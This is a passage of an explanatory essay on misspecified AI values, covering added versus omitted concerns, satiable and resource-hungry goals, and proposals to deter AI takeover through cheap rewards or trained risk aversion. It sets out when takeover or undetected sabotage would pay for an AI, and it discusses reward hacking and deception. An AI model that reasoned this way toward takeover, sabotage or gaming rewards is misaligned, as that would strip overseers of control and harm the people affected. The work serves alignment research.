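Neither error is always worse. Omitting a concern does the most damage when other good things depend on it, because nothing can make up for its absence. An added concern is most harmful when human concerns can replace one another and the AI values each further unit of the extra as much as the last, because it then has no reason to stop before it has used up the whole budget. When the values of different concerns add together and each has diminishing returns, the two errors do about the same harm until the AI gives the extra too much weight.

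These results also depend on the floor, meaning how low the omitted attribute can fall. If it can fall far below zero, an omission can be ruinous even when value is a sum, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. The additions in the table all use a lot of resources. An addition that a small part of the budget could fully satisfy would do little harm in any of the three cases.

### Being close everywhere

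Raising one weight from 0.99 to 1.01 can leave people with nothing, but Wentworth argues in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that approximate values are fine as long as they are approximately right everywhere. He sees Goodhart's law as a problem of generalization, in which a score that works in familiar situations fails in others.

A short proof supports him. Suppose the AI's score is never more than ε away from true value. Let *b* be the best outcome for people and *c* the one the AI chooses. The AI prefers its own choice, so *V*(*c*) is at least *V*(*b*), and therefore

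$$U(c) \ge V(c) - \varepsilon \ge V(b) - \varepsilon \ge U(b) - 2\varepsilon$$

If the AI is within one point of people's values for every possible outcome, people lose at most two points, however hard it optimizes.

The AI with a weight of 1.01 doesn't meet this condition. When it spends the whole budget on the extra, it assigns the result a value of 20.2, while people assign it zero. A small error in a weight leads to a large error in value when the quantity being weighted can grow. A developer might never have seen the AI spend the budget this way. If the extra hardly varied in the training examples, the AI's score would have matched human judgements of those examples almost perfectly, much as a learned score ranked robot arms well until one of them began to spin.

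Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20, he decided to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and he ended up reading light, easy books. This looked to him like a crude measure rather than a failure to generalize to some strange new situation. But it fits Wentworth's account if "everywhere" includes easy books. Page count was a fair measure of what Tyre wanted until he started choosing books so that he could read more pages.

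The condition is very demanding. Laidlaw and colleagues report that, in many realistic cases, a score differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They therefore require only that the two correlate in the situations an AI ordinarily encounters, and they rely on a penalty to keep the AI near those situations.

The proof allows some error, provided the AI does not underrate the best outcome by much and does not overrate the one it chooses. An AI could be very wrong about how bad a terrible outcome is without doing any harm, as long as it still rated that outcome well below the best one. Developers could therefore concentrate on finding outcomes that an AI rates very highly and checking whether people agree.

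Tyre hopes that with enough examples, such as a trillion descriptions of happy people, an AI might learn a concept of happiness whose remaining mistakes concern only things that don't matter. He would accept an AI that slightly preferred people who run on computers, but he would be horrified by one that preferred people who only acted happy and felt nothing. Yet everyone in the examples would presumably be conscious, so the AI might not learn from the examples alone which of these differences matters.

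## An otherwise human-aligned AI with one extra goal: satiable or resource-hungry

Suppose the care-home AI cares about everything the families care about, privacy included, and has one extra goal. In one version, it wants a top mark for each rota it draws up. In another, it wants the world to contain as many copies of a certain wallpaper pattern as possible. Both goals are added concerns, and neither does much harm while the AI only runs the home.

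The first AI's wish for top marks is a satiable goal, which means that a modest amount of resources satisfies it almost completely. The manager can satisfy it by giving those marks, which takes no resources. The second AI's wish for endless copies is a resource-hungry goal, which more resources always serve better, without levelling off. Nobody can satisfy it, because there could always be one more copy.

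A small change to a goal can determine whether it is satiable or resource-hungry. An AI that wants a top mark on each task it receives is content once it has them, but an AI that wants as many top marks as possible would want billions of easy tasks. It also matters whether the AI wants the mark for its own sake or to protect some other objective, which OpenAI notes is possible. So the evidence that some models seek high scores does not show whether high scores would satisfy them.

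### How the extra goal comes to dominate

Carlsmith argues that the most resource-hungry part of an AI's values will eventually dominate its use of resources. To see why, let the AI spend *x* units on human concerns and *y* units on wallpaper, and let it value the result at

$$V = \ln x + 0.001\,y$$

Another unit spent on people adds about 1/*x*, which shrinks as they get more, while another unit spent on wallpaper always adds 0.001. The AI therefore spends everything on people until they have 1,000 units, then spends the rest on wallpaper.

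| Units the AI controls | Spent on people | Spent on wallpaper | Wallpaper's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

If the AI has 500 units, nobody could detect the extra goal from its spending. If it has a million, it spends nearly all of them on wallpaper, although people keep their 1,000 units.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI will have a resource-hungry part. He also points out that an AI might get 99 percent of its available utility from very few resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1 percent. Such an AI would still fill the galaxies with wallpaper if it had them, but it would have much less reason to seize them, especially if the attempt could fail.

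### When takeover pays

Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI, a failed one 0, and cooperation with humans *s*. If *p* is the chance of success, takeover has the higher expected value when

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 > s, \qquad \text{or } p > s$$

If cooperation gives the AI 99 percent of what it could ever get, *s* is 0.99, and takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. A risk-neutral AI with a linear goal, for which twice the resources are worth twice as much, is far harder to deter. If people offer it 1 percent of all resources, *s* is 0.01, and takeover is the better choice at any chance of success above 1 percent. If takeover had an even chance of success, people would have to offer the AI more than half of all resources to deter it.

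Carlsmith's framework for these decisions also includes how much the AI dislikes failing and what it would have to do to take over. Setting the value of failure at 0 leaves out the first factor. If the linear AI instead valued failure at −1, making it as bad as a successful takeover is good, it would need a chance of success above 50.5 percent, not 1 percent.

The value of *s* also depends on what people do with the world. People have no use for a galaxy of wallpaper, so a future under human control might be almost worthless to the second care-home AI unless people agreed to make some. Two proposals from 2026 try to raise *s*, one by giving AIs what they already want and the other by changing how much they want.

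### Granting the cheap wishes

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares an AI's unintended wishes to hunger. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if it were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to give people honest ways to eat. Similarly, a developer that withholds a high score from a score-seeking AI gives it a reason to cheat for one, even though granting the score would take almost no resources.

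The developer first has to find out what would satisfy the AI. Redwood Research suggests choosing a task like those the AI will do once deployed, and setting a neutral outcome, such as the average recent score, that the AI gets if the developer catches it misbehaving. The developer then offers the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward *S*, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a gamble. The gamble gives a 99 percent chance of whatever the AI wants most that takes few resources to provide, and a 1 percent chance of the neutral outcome. The developer adjusts *S* until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, and repeats the experiment on other kinds of task. From then on, the AI receives *S* on every task unless the developer catches it undermining human control.

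If that worked perfectly, cooperation would be worth 0.99 to the AI by construction. But the method assumes that the wish concerns one task at a time. If an AI wanted its developer to store its weights permanently, the developer couldn't honestly vary the offer between experiments, because it ultimately either stores them or doesn't. And a company would have to give up a lot to grant an AI's wish to influence the models it deploys.

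An early trial shows how hard it is to find out what a model wants. A Redwood Research author gave Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of the essay and a history question, and offered it a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one attempt Claude reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. It said it did not think it had hidden preferences of this kind. That could be true, but in a summary of its reasoning it denied being a "reward-seeker", which suggests it thought admitting to such a wish would be unwelcome.

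The proposal could also backfire. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motivations are 90 percent satisfiable with few resources and 10 percent ambitious, and warns that satisfying the first kind leaves only the ambitious kind to guide its choices.

For example, suppose a full score is worth 0.9 to the AI and advancing its ambition is worth 0.1. Honest work earns the full score, while secret sabotage advances the ambition but spoils the work and halves the score. Honesty is then worth 0.9 and sabotage only 0.55. If the developer instead guarantees the full score for any work that looks cooperative, honesty is still worth 0.9, but undetected sabotage is worth 1.0. The score no longer affects the choice because it is the same either way, just as privacy didn't affect the choice when every plan respected it equally.

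Satisfying the AI's wish still helps deter sabotage, because the AI would lose its guaranteed score if the developer caught it. If the AI values being caught at 0, sabotage is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10 percent. And if the remaining 10 percent of the AI's motivation were a wish to help, the guaranteed score would let it help even on work that nobody can grade. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to be fairly confident that the remaining motivation won't be something worse.

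A satisfied AI might also get lazy. If wanting reward kept it working after its program had failed the tests ten times, it might now stop at the third failure. A little extra training could restore the effort, but might also teach the AI not to be content with what it has.

As a follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deliberately giving a model a satiable wish for a high score, much like a student's wish for good grades. If training accidentally rewards cheating, it is then meant to strengthen this wish and not a more dangerous one. *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* describes how to switch this wish off when the model is in use. Developers tell the model that its score is 1 whatever it does, and hope that only its good motives then guide its actions.

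### Preferring a sure $40

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) are wary of compensating AIs with points, because an AI that cares about points might also want paperclips without limit. They propose training AIs to be risk-averse in real resources, such as money and computing power, because these are useful for almost any goal. Such an AI would prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

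They recommend a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, in which an AI with wealth *w* values it at

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

By this formula, $40 is worth 0.33 and the gamble 0.32. The formula never rises above 1, and $800 is already worth 0.9997. A function that rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, like the logarithm in the wallpaper example, would not be enough, because a large enough prize would outweigh any payment.

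If *q* is the chance the AI sees of people paying it *x* dollars as promised, cooperation is worth *q*(1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>). Taking over the universe is worth almost exactly *p*. Cooperation is better when

$$x > 100 \ln \frac{q}{q - p}$$

| Chance of successful takeover (*p*) | Chance of payment (*q*) | Smallest sufficient payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 98% | 99% | $460 |
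| 99% | 99% | None |

The first row is Thornley and MacAskill's example. If the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year, $394 today is worth as much to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day. They suggest paying much more than the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may deserve fair treatment for their own sake.

Developers would not have to get the level of risk aversion exactly right. An AI with a ten-thousandth of this risk aversion would be almost risk-neutral about a $1,000 bet, yet people could still buy its cooperation for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a very capable AI's work would easily cover that. Too much risk aversion would be a problem, though, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than wait for a 51 percent chance of receiving $394.

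The proposal would in effect make a resource-hungry goal satiable. Thornley and MacAskill reason that an AI that wants paperclips without limit, and knows what money can buy, will gamble with money as freely as it would with paperclips. Training it not to gamble with money would then have to make it irrational, give it false beliefs or change what it wants. The first two would make it worse at its other tasks, so they conjecture that training will change what it wants.

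### Power as insurance

Even a small goal can give an AI a reason to seek power. If an AI's only goal were to keep one particular house standing, a guard would help, and so would control of the fire brigade, the planning office and eventually any government that might build a road there. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many different goals. He adds that the claim may not help much in predicting what an AI will do, because we cannot always rank the AI's options by how much power they give.

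How much the AI could gain by taking power also matters. If the house has a 99 percent chance of surviving under human control, taking all the power in the world could raise that chance by at most 1 percentage point, and the attempt could put the house at risk. The house-loving AI is therefore in the same position as the AI with *s* = 0.99. This changes if it wants the house to stand for a million years, because no promise made today could make that likely. So a goal that needs very few resources can still be hard to satisfy if it reaches far into the future.

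A very cautious AI can prefer to cooperate even when seizing power could prevent a disaster. Thornley and MacAskill test this with an AI that wants blue paperclips and dreads red ones. It faces a 20 percent chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent. Rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, so it cuts the risk of disaster to 10 percent. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51 percent chance of being paid, and it can spend the money on blue paperclips that would partly offset the disaster. The chance of a disaster with no such offset is then 9.8 percent. The AI cooperates because it considers that outcome much worse than a partly offset disaster.

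### Promises and certain winners

Both proposals fail if the AI doesn't believe the offer. In the first calculation, an AI that thinks it has only an 80 percent chance of receiving its reward values cooperation at 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, so it would prefer takeover once the chance of success exceeds about 79 percent, rather than 99 percent. The AI has good reason to doubt the offer because developers control almost everything it sees, people often make fake offers to AIs in tests, and a company that no longer needs the AI's help has less reason to deliver the reward.

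Thornley and MacAskill reply that small payments are easier to believe in, since a capable AI can work out that they cost the company almost nothing. They recommend actually paying AIs, from training onwards, to build a track record, and perhaps setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. A risk-averse AI doesn't have to trust the company completely, as long as it thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. An outsider could not easily bribe it away, since it would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the whole universe.

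Payment also works badly when nobody can judge the work. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* doubts that an AI capable enough to help build a safe superintelligence would ever gain more from helping than from taking over, because people would need a reliable way to check its work and credit it fairly. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, when people can judge the results. A five-year delay raises the $394 to about $633. Delayed payment may not tempt an AI that expects society to have changed beyond recognition by then.

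Neither proposal deters an AI that is sure it would win. Redwood Research concedes that a vastly superhuman AI would probably not stay under human control unless it was mostly aligned. Weaker AIs might also overestimate their chances of winning, and testing what an AI wants by having it choose between lotteries may not reveal this overconfidence.

Thornley and MacAskill answer that less powerful AIs will come first, possibly as earlier versions of the same AI partway through training. Those AIs would have to worry that an apparent opportunity was a test. People could pay them to reveal what they want and to help align their successors. This seems the best use of either proposal, but it depends on people using the time before more powerful AIs arrive well. A patient AI could accept its wages, reveal nothing and wait for better odds.

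### Can training make an AI risk-averse?

In an online discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, a reader found it odd to expect that developers could make a superintelligence cautious if they couldn't stop it from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips. Thornley and MacAskill think caution is easier to teach because it is easier to grade. A formula gives the right choice between two gambles, but nobody can be sure whether a million lines of code meets every instruction. They think the chance that training would work on a superintelligence is good enough to justify trying, though they don't claim it would work reliably.

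Developers can train only on small gambles, so the safety benefit depends on whether the caution carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then offered it imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The best methods raised the rate at which it chose the safe option from about 2 percent to about 70 percent. That is a large improvement, but still far too unreliable to protect anyone from a real takeover attempt.

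Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead described a cautious character with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models to act as if they always had this description in front of them, without showing them the format of the test. In two of the models, this method held up better than direct training on gambles when the researchers changed how the decisions were presented. It made one of the others too cautious to take good bets. All four also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which was not a goal of the training.

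Without such training, most leading models are becoming less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which they chose between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent when the sure payment was about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 when it was about 9.3, while GPT-5.6 was close to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

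The trend suggests that developers shouldn't expect caution to appear by itself, but it doesn't show that newer models have resource-hungry goals. A model may just be calculating the averages and picking the larger one, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what an agent does when the stakes are real.

### Would shared human concerns hold the goal back?

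The AIs in these calculations care about nothing except the extra goal. The care-home AI also cares about people, and a takeover would cost them something, if only control of their own future. Let *L* be the size of that loss by the AI's own values, on a scale where fully achieving the extra goal is worth 1. To keep the example simple, assume that a failed attempt leaves people unharmed. Takeover then pays when

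$$p\,(1 - L) > s$$

| Loss to people (*L*) | Chance of success needed if *s* = 0.99 | Chance of success needed if *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 0.05 | Never pays | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | Never pays | 2% |
| 0.995 | Never pays | Never pays |

When the extra goal is already 99 percent satisfied, a slight concern for people is enough to stop an AI that is certain to win. It has only 0.01 to gain, so it stops if it weighs the loss to people at more than 0.01. The wallpaper AI has 0.99 to gain, so it stops only if it minds the loss to people almost as much as it values all the wallpaper it could make.

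That gap widens as the AI becomes able to gain more resources. If it discovers that it could reach a million times more galaxies, takeover becomes a million times more attractive under a linear goal, but hardly more attractive under a satiable one. The loss to the people alive today stays the same. Concern for people may therefore stop an AI with a resource-hungry goal from taking over when it can reach only Earth's resources, but fail to stop it once it can reach further.

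The result also depends on what the AI's concern for people includes. Suppose an AI could take over and then keep everyone healthy, safe and among friends. If it values self-government as people do, it will still count people's loss of self-government as serious. If its training omitted that concern, perhaps because the comparisons never put self-government at risk, *L* could be close to zero. Little would then weigh against the extra goal, so an omitted concern can make an added one dangerous. Concern for people also protects them only if it affects the AI's choices at the crucial moment, and Mythos 5's apparent concern for outsiders often failed to affect its choices in the middle of a long task.

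Training an AI to be risk-averse could distort the concerns it shares with us. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that cares only about human welfare and treats welfare as cautiously as money. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. At worst, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They therefore advise companies to pair this kind of risk aversion with following instructions within firm rules, not with a goal of maximizing welfare.

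## Whether the distinction survives when an AI's concepts differ from ours

Each month, the residents of the care home fill in a form that asks them to rate their own welfare. Suppose the AI cares about the ratings. Let *h* be a resident's true welfare and *e* the reporting error, which is positive when the resident claims to be better off than they are. The report is then

$$r = h + e$$

Humans value *h*, and the AI values *r*. Whether the AI has added or omitted a concern depends on how we describe the home.

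| Attributes in the description | Human value | AI's value | The AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and reporting error | *h* | *h* + *e* | Adds a concern for error |
| Report and reporting error | *r* − *e* | *r* | Omits a concern about false reports |
| Welfare and report | *h* | *r* | Omits welfare and adds reports |

The AI makes the same choices in every row. The label changes because an attribute counts as a concern if changing it while holding the other listed attributes fixed can change the value, so the result depends on what else is listed. Raising the error with welfare held fixed raises the report, which only the AI cares about. If the report is held fixed instead, raising the error means lowering welfare, which only humans care about.

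### Why every mismatch is both

The same thing happens whenever both values are weighted sums and neither is a multiple of the other. Let *u* be the list of human weights and *v* the AI's, and let *u* · *v* be the sum of the products of matching weights. A change *d* in the attributes alters human value by *u* · *d* and the AI's value by *v* · *d*. Now consider the change

$$d = v - \frac{u \cdot v}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

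It changes human value by *u* · *v* − *u* · *v*, which is zero, but raises the AI's value. Swapping *u* and *v* gives a change that matters to humans but not to the AI. So every such AI cares about something humans don't and ignores something humans care about.

This includes an AI that only gives human concerns the wrong weights. Suppose humans value safety *s* and comfort *c* equally, while the AI counts safety ten times as much, so its value is 10*s* + *c*. If it gives up one unit of comfort for one of safety, humans are indifferent and the AI gains 9. If it gives up ten units of comfort for one of safety, the AI is indifferent and humans lose 9. If we instead describe the home by safety and the total *t* = *s* + *c*, humans value *t* and the AI values *t* + 9*s*, so the same difference in weights becomes purely an added concern for safety.

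Except in two extreme cases, we need a reason to prefer one list of attributes before we can call a difference between an AI's values and ours an addition or an omission. An AI that completely reverses human values cares about exactly the changes that humans care about, so it neither adds nor omits concerns. An AI that cares about nothing only omits them.

### Looking for the right attributes in causes

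Philosophers of causation have a similar problem. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, points out that we can describe people by height and weight, or by the sum and difference of the two numbers, without losing information. The second description seems perverse, but it is hard to say why.

Spirtes considers two particles on a line, at positions 2 and 3. One could instead describe them by *C*, which is twice the first position plus the second, and *D*, which is the first plus twice the second. *C* is 7 and *D* is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes *C* to 3 and *D* to 6, so changing one quantity in the first description changes two in the second. The reverse also holds, because changing *C* alone requires moving both particles.

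In this case the positions have a better claim to be the real variables, because the particles are in different places and nothing could reliably coordinate them at the same instant. But Spirtes notes that this argument fails for many things people study, such as inflation and national income, which don't occupy separate places. Doctors used to measure total cholesterol, which combines a kind that causes heart attacks with a kind that prevents them. One drug might change only the harmful kind, while another might change the total without changing the difference between the two kinds.

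*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to a general class of linear models. *The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward, 2015) nevertheless defends criteria for preferring some variables to others, based on what one can do by intervening. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) uses statistical methods to detect variables that mix several things together, by looking for independent sources of variation in the data.

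In the care home, these ideas seem to favour listing welfare and error. Better food raises welfare without affecting the error, and a nurse who stands over residents as they write raises the error without affecting welfare. On that list, the AI has an added concern. In a second home, where everyone politely writes 8 however they feel, better food changes welfare but not the report, and a new form might change the report but not welfare. Welfare and report then seem the natural pair to list, and on that list the AI both omits a concern and adds one. An AI that took over filling in the forms could turn the first home into the second, so the answer that causal structure gives may depend on how powerful the AI is.

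### Concepts that different minds share

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as quoted on the reference page *Natural abstraction*, predicts that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same high-level concepts. If the hypothesis is correct, those concepts could supply the list.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept must translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but each explains them with a hidden variable of their own. Each variable has to account for everything the two parts have in common. Alice can then be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if one could work hers out from either part alone. (The condition is necessary because Bob might simply use one of the parts as his variable.)

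Temperature is the standard example. Two distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be measured from either one. Given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide no further information about the other. Not every pair of things has such a variable, but welfare may come close to being one, since it affects a resident's sleep, appetite and conversation. If so, an AI that modelled residents well would have the information it needed to represent their welfare, whether or not it cared about their welfare.

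This still doesn't provide a list of attributes. Under the theorem, two variables are equivalent if each determines the other. Anyone who knows a resident's welfare and reporting error can work out the report, and anyone who knows the report and the error can work out the welfare. So if either pair meets the conditions, the other does too.

Experiments on neural networks have a similar limitation. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which researchers proposed in 2024, holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with model size alone. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent global convergence, though models still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

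*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers connected all the items with the set of links that had the smallest total length, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models generally shared more links. But when they also required linked items to be about equally far apart in both models, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

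Even if humans and the AI agreed on every distance between residents, that would not settle whether the AI has added a concern or omitted one. If we plot the residents by welfare (*h*) and error (*e*) and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new axes are *h* + *e* and *h* − *e*, apart from a constant factor, and all the distances stay the same. The AI values only the first new axis, which is the report, while humans value both equally, since *h* is half of their sum. The AI's added concern for *e* on the original axes is therefore an omitted concern for *h* − *e* on the new ones.

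A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, similarly points out that two colours can be close together in one standard colour system but not in another. Another reader replies that research on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid choosing any such system. That seems right, but it also means that the theory can't be used to decide which system to choose.

The essay compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. Agreement between concepts can be real and still depend on those pressures. For example, image classifiers label ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but a barely visible change can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. Classifiers trained to give consistent answers at several resolutions have concepts closer to human ones. An attack that makes one of them label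 a picture of a cloud a mountain adds a dark outline and uses the cloud's white as snow, so a person can see the mountain too.

People disagree about whether goodness is such a shared concept. In *Dialogue* (2026), the AI safety researcher Davidad argues that language models began to grasp a natural concept of Good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, while accepting that models still often try to deceive their users. The other participant thinks that neither humans nor models have found such a concept, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations.

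*An Ontology of Representations* offers a less ambitious explanation of the convergence: AI systems are learning "the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories". This would disappoint anyone who hoped that nature supplied the list of concepts, but it may be enough here. "Added" and "omitted" both compare an AI with humans, so human concepts are the obvious place to start.

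### What people count as a separate concern

According to Hedden and Muñoz, one sign that two dimensions of value are distinct is that a person can regret something about an option even though it is no worse overall than the alternative. Suppose a family chooses between two equally good homes, one with slightly better food and the other with honest reports. If they choose the food and still regret not knowing the truth, honest reporting is a concern in its own right. In that case, the ratings AI omits a concern, even if we describe the home in terms of welfare and error.

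People don't always agree on a single list of concerns, though. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that adding pleasure to a life can make it worse by making it unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz imagine a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another that scores 100 and 50. One could treat balance as a third dimension, on which the second life does badly, or say that each further unit of pleasure adds less than the last. An AI that just adds up pleasure and meaning omits a concern on the first account, while on the second it has all the right concerns but combines them wrongly.

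### When a better model of the world has no place for a goal

An AI's ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world and its goals, may change as it learns. A goal that depends on the old concepts may then lose its meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

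As a remedy, de Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, then evaluating the result with the old goal. A program chooses the translation that makes each model as good as possible at predicting what the other predicts. In a small test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then discovers that there are five. The program matches each end with the corresponding old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The agent still goes to the right-hand end.

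A goal about a middle place is harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. The same translation gives the fourth of the five places a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent moves to the fourth. That keeps it second from the right, but it could just as reasonably have stayed third from the left. Its old goal did not distinguish between the two, so it seems wrong to say that the agent has added or omitted a concern.

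The method works only for models with a limited number of states, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever it learns, could avoid the crisis. But then the agent might manipulate its inputs, as the care-home AI might inflate the ratings. A concern for ratings could survive a change of ontology more easily than a concern for welfare, because a rating remains a number on a form whatever the AI learns about minds, whereas "welfare" might turn out to cover several states with little in common.

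Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why human values are exposed to this difficulty. People mostly value things they infer, such as another person's happiness, and they want those things to be real. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but they overlook killings the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news, which is the ratings error on a larger scale.

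Some things people value may not exist. Suppose a widow in the care home wants her late husband's ghost to be at peace. If the AI doesn't believe in ghosts and gives them no weight, it omits a concern on her view, but on its own view there is nothing to omit. It could still leave his chair by the window because she would mind losing it, but that would be out of concern for her, not for him.

According to Wentworth, an AI that uses the human model of the world may make bad predictions, while one that uses a better model may find that some human values have no meaning in it. This problem is probably worse for some concepts than for others. Wentworth argues that even an alien could recognize trees as a pattern, because learning about one tree helps to predict others.

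### Distorted concerns

Carlsmith describes an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. He thinks it is much less clear than in the paperclip case how much optimization would make this AI behave very differently from one with the right concepts.

Suppose the care-home AI considers a statement honest if every word of it is true. A daughter asks whether her mother is eating well, and the AI replies that she finishes everything on her plate, but doesn't mention that it has halved the portions. This AI cares about something very like honesty, and would accept real losses to avoid a literal lie. Giving that concern more weight would not help, because the AI already thinks its answer is honest.

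We can call this a distorted concern. The feeding robot whose score kept rising as the spoon went past the patient's mouth also had one. One could split honesty into telling the literal truth and not misleading people, and say the AI omits the second. That may be a useful way to fix the distortion, but people usually notice the need for such a split only after something has gone wrong. It is also hard to say how distorted a concept is because, as Wentworth told Grace, nobody knows how to measure "slightly off".

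### Using labels for repair and outcomes for tests

The labels can still help a developer find and fix an error, as long as everyone understands they are relative to human concepts. If the ratings AI has an added concern for error, the developer might make the forms anonymous so there is less error to encourage. If it omits a concern about false reports, the developer might audit the forms and subtract any error found. If it omits welfare, the developer might replace the ratings with direct evidence, such as sleep and appetite. If done perfectly, all three repairs would lead the AI to pursue true welfare.

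They can fail in different ways when done imperfectly. Suppose an hour of care raises the residents' total welfare by 1 point, while an hour of coaching them to fill in the form raises their total rating by 2 points and does nothing for their welfare. The AI chooses coaching. An audit then finds and subtracts 80 percent of the error, so an hour of coaching is worth only 0.4 to the AI, and it switches to care. But if the AI later invents a form of coaching that raises the total rating by 6 points an hour, an hour of the new coaching is still worth 1.2 after the same correction, and the AI switches back to coaching.

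How much harm the AI does depends on which outcomes it can reach and which it chooses, and we can measure that without labels. In every row of the table at the start, when the AI has ten hours and no audit, it spends them all on coaching, and the residents miss out on 10 points of welfare.

The same goes for the earlier comparison in which humans had four equal concerns and the squares of the attributes could add up to at most 100. If θ is the angle between the human and AI lists of weights, an AI that fully optimizes its own value gives people

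$$U = 20\cos\theta$$

Omitting one of the four concerns makes an angle of 30 degrees, and adding a fifth of equal weight makes an angle of about 27 degrees, which is why the omission did slightly more harm. Giving one concern three times its proper weight also makes an angle of 30 degrees, so it does as much harm as omitting one. The budget is a fact about the world, and any new description that leaves it unchanged also leaves the angle unchanged.

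Developers don't know the human weights, but they can give an AI more and more freedom to optimize in a simulation and ask people to judge the results. The judges must use evidence other than the signal the AI is optimizing. If they know the care home only through its ratings, the coaching will look like a success, so someone has to visit and check on the residents.

People also have to understand what they are judging. Wentworth points out that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern person's model of the world, and a powerful AI could propose things that fit as badly into ours. Developers could restrict the AI to plans that people can evaluate, but this would rule out some that might have turned out well.
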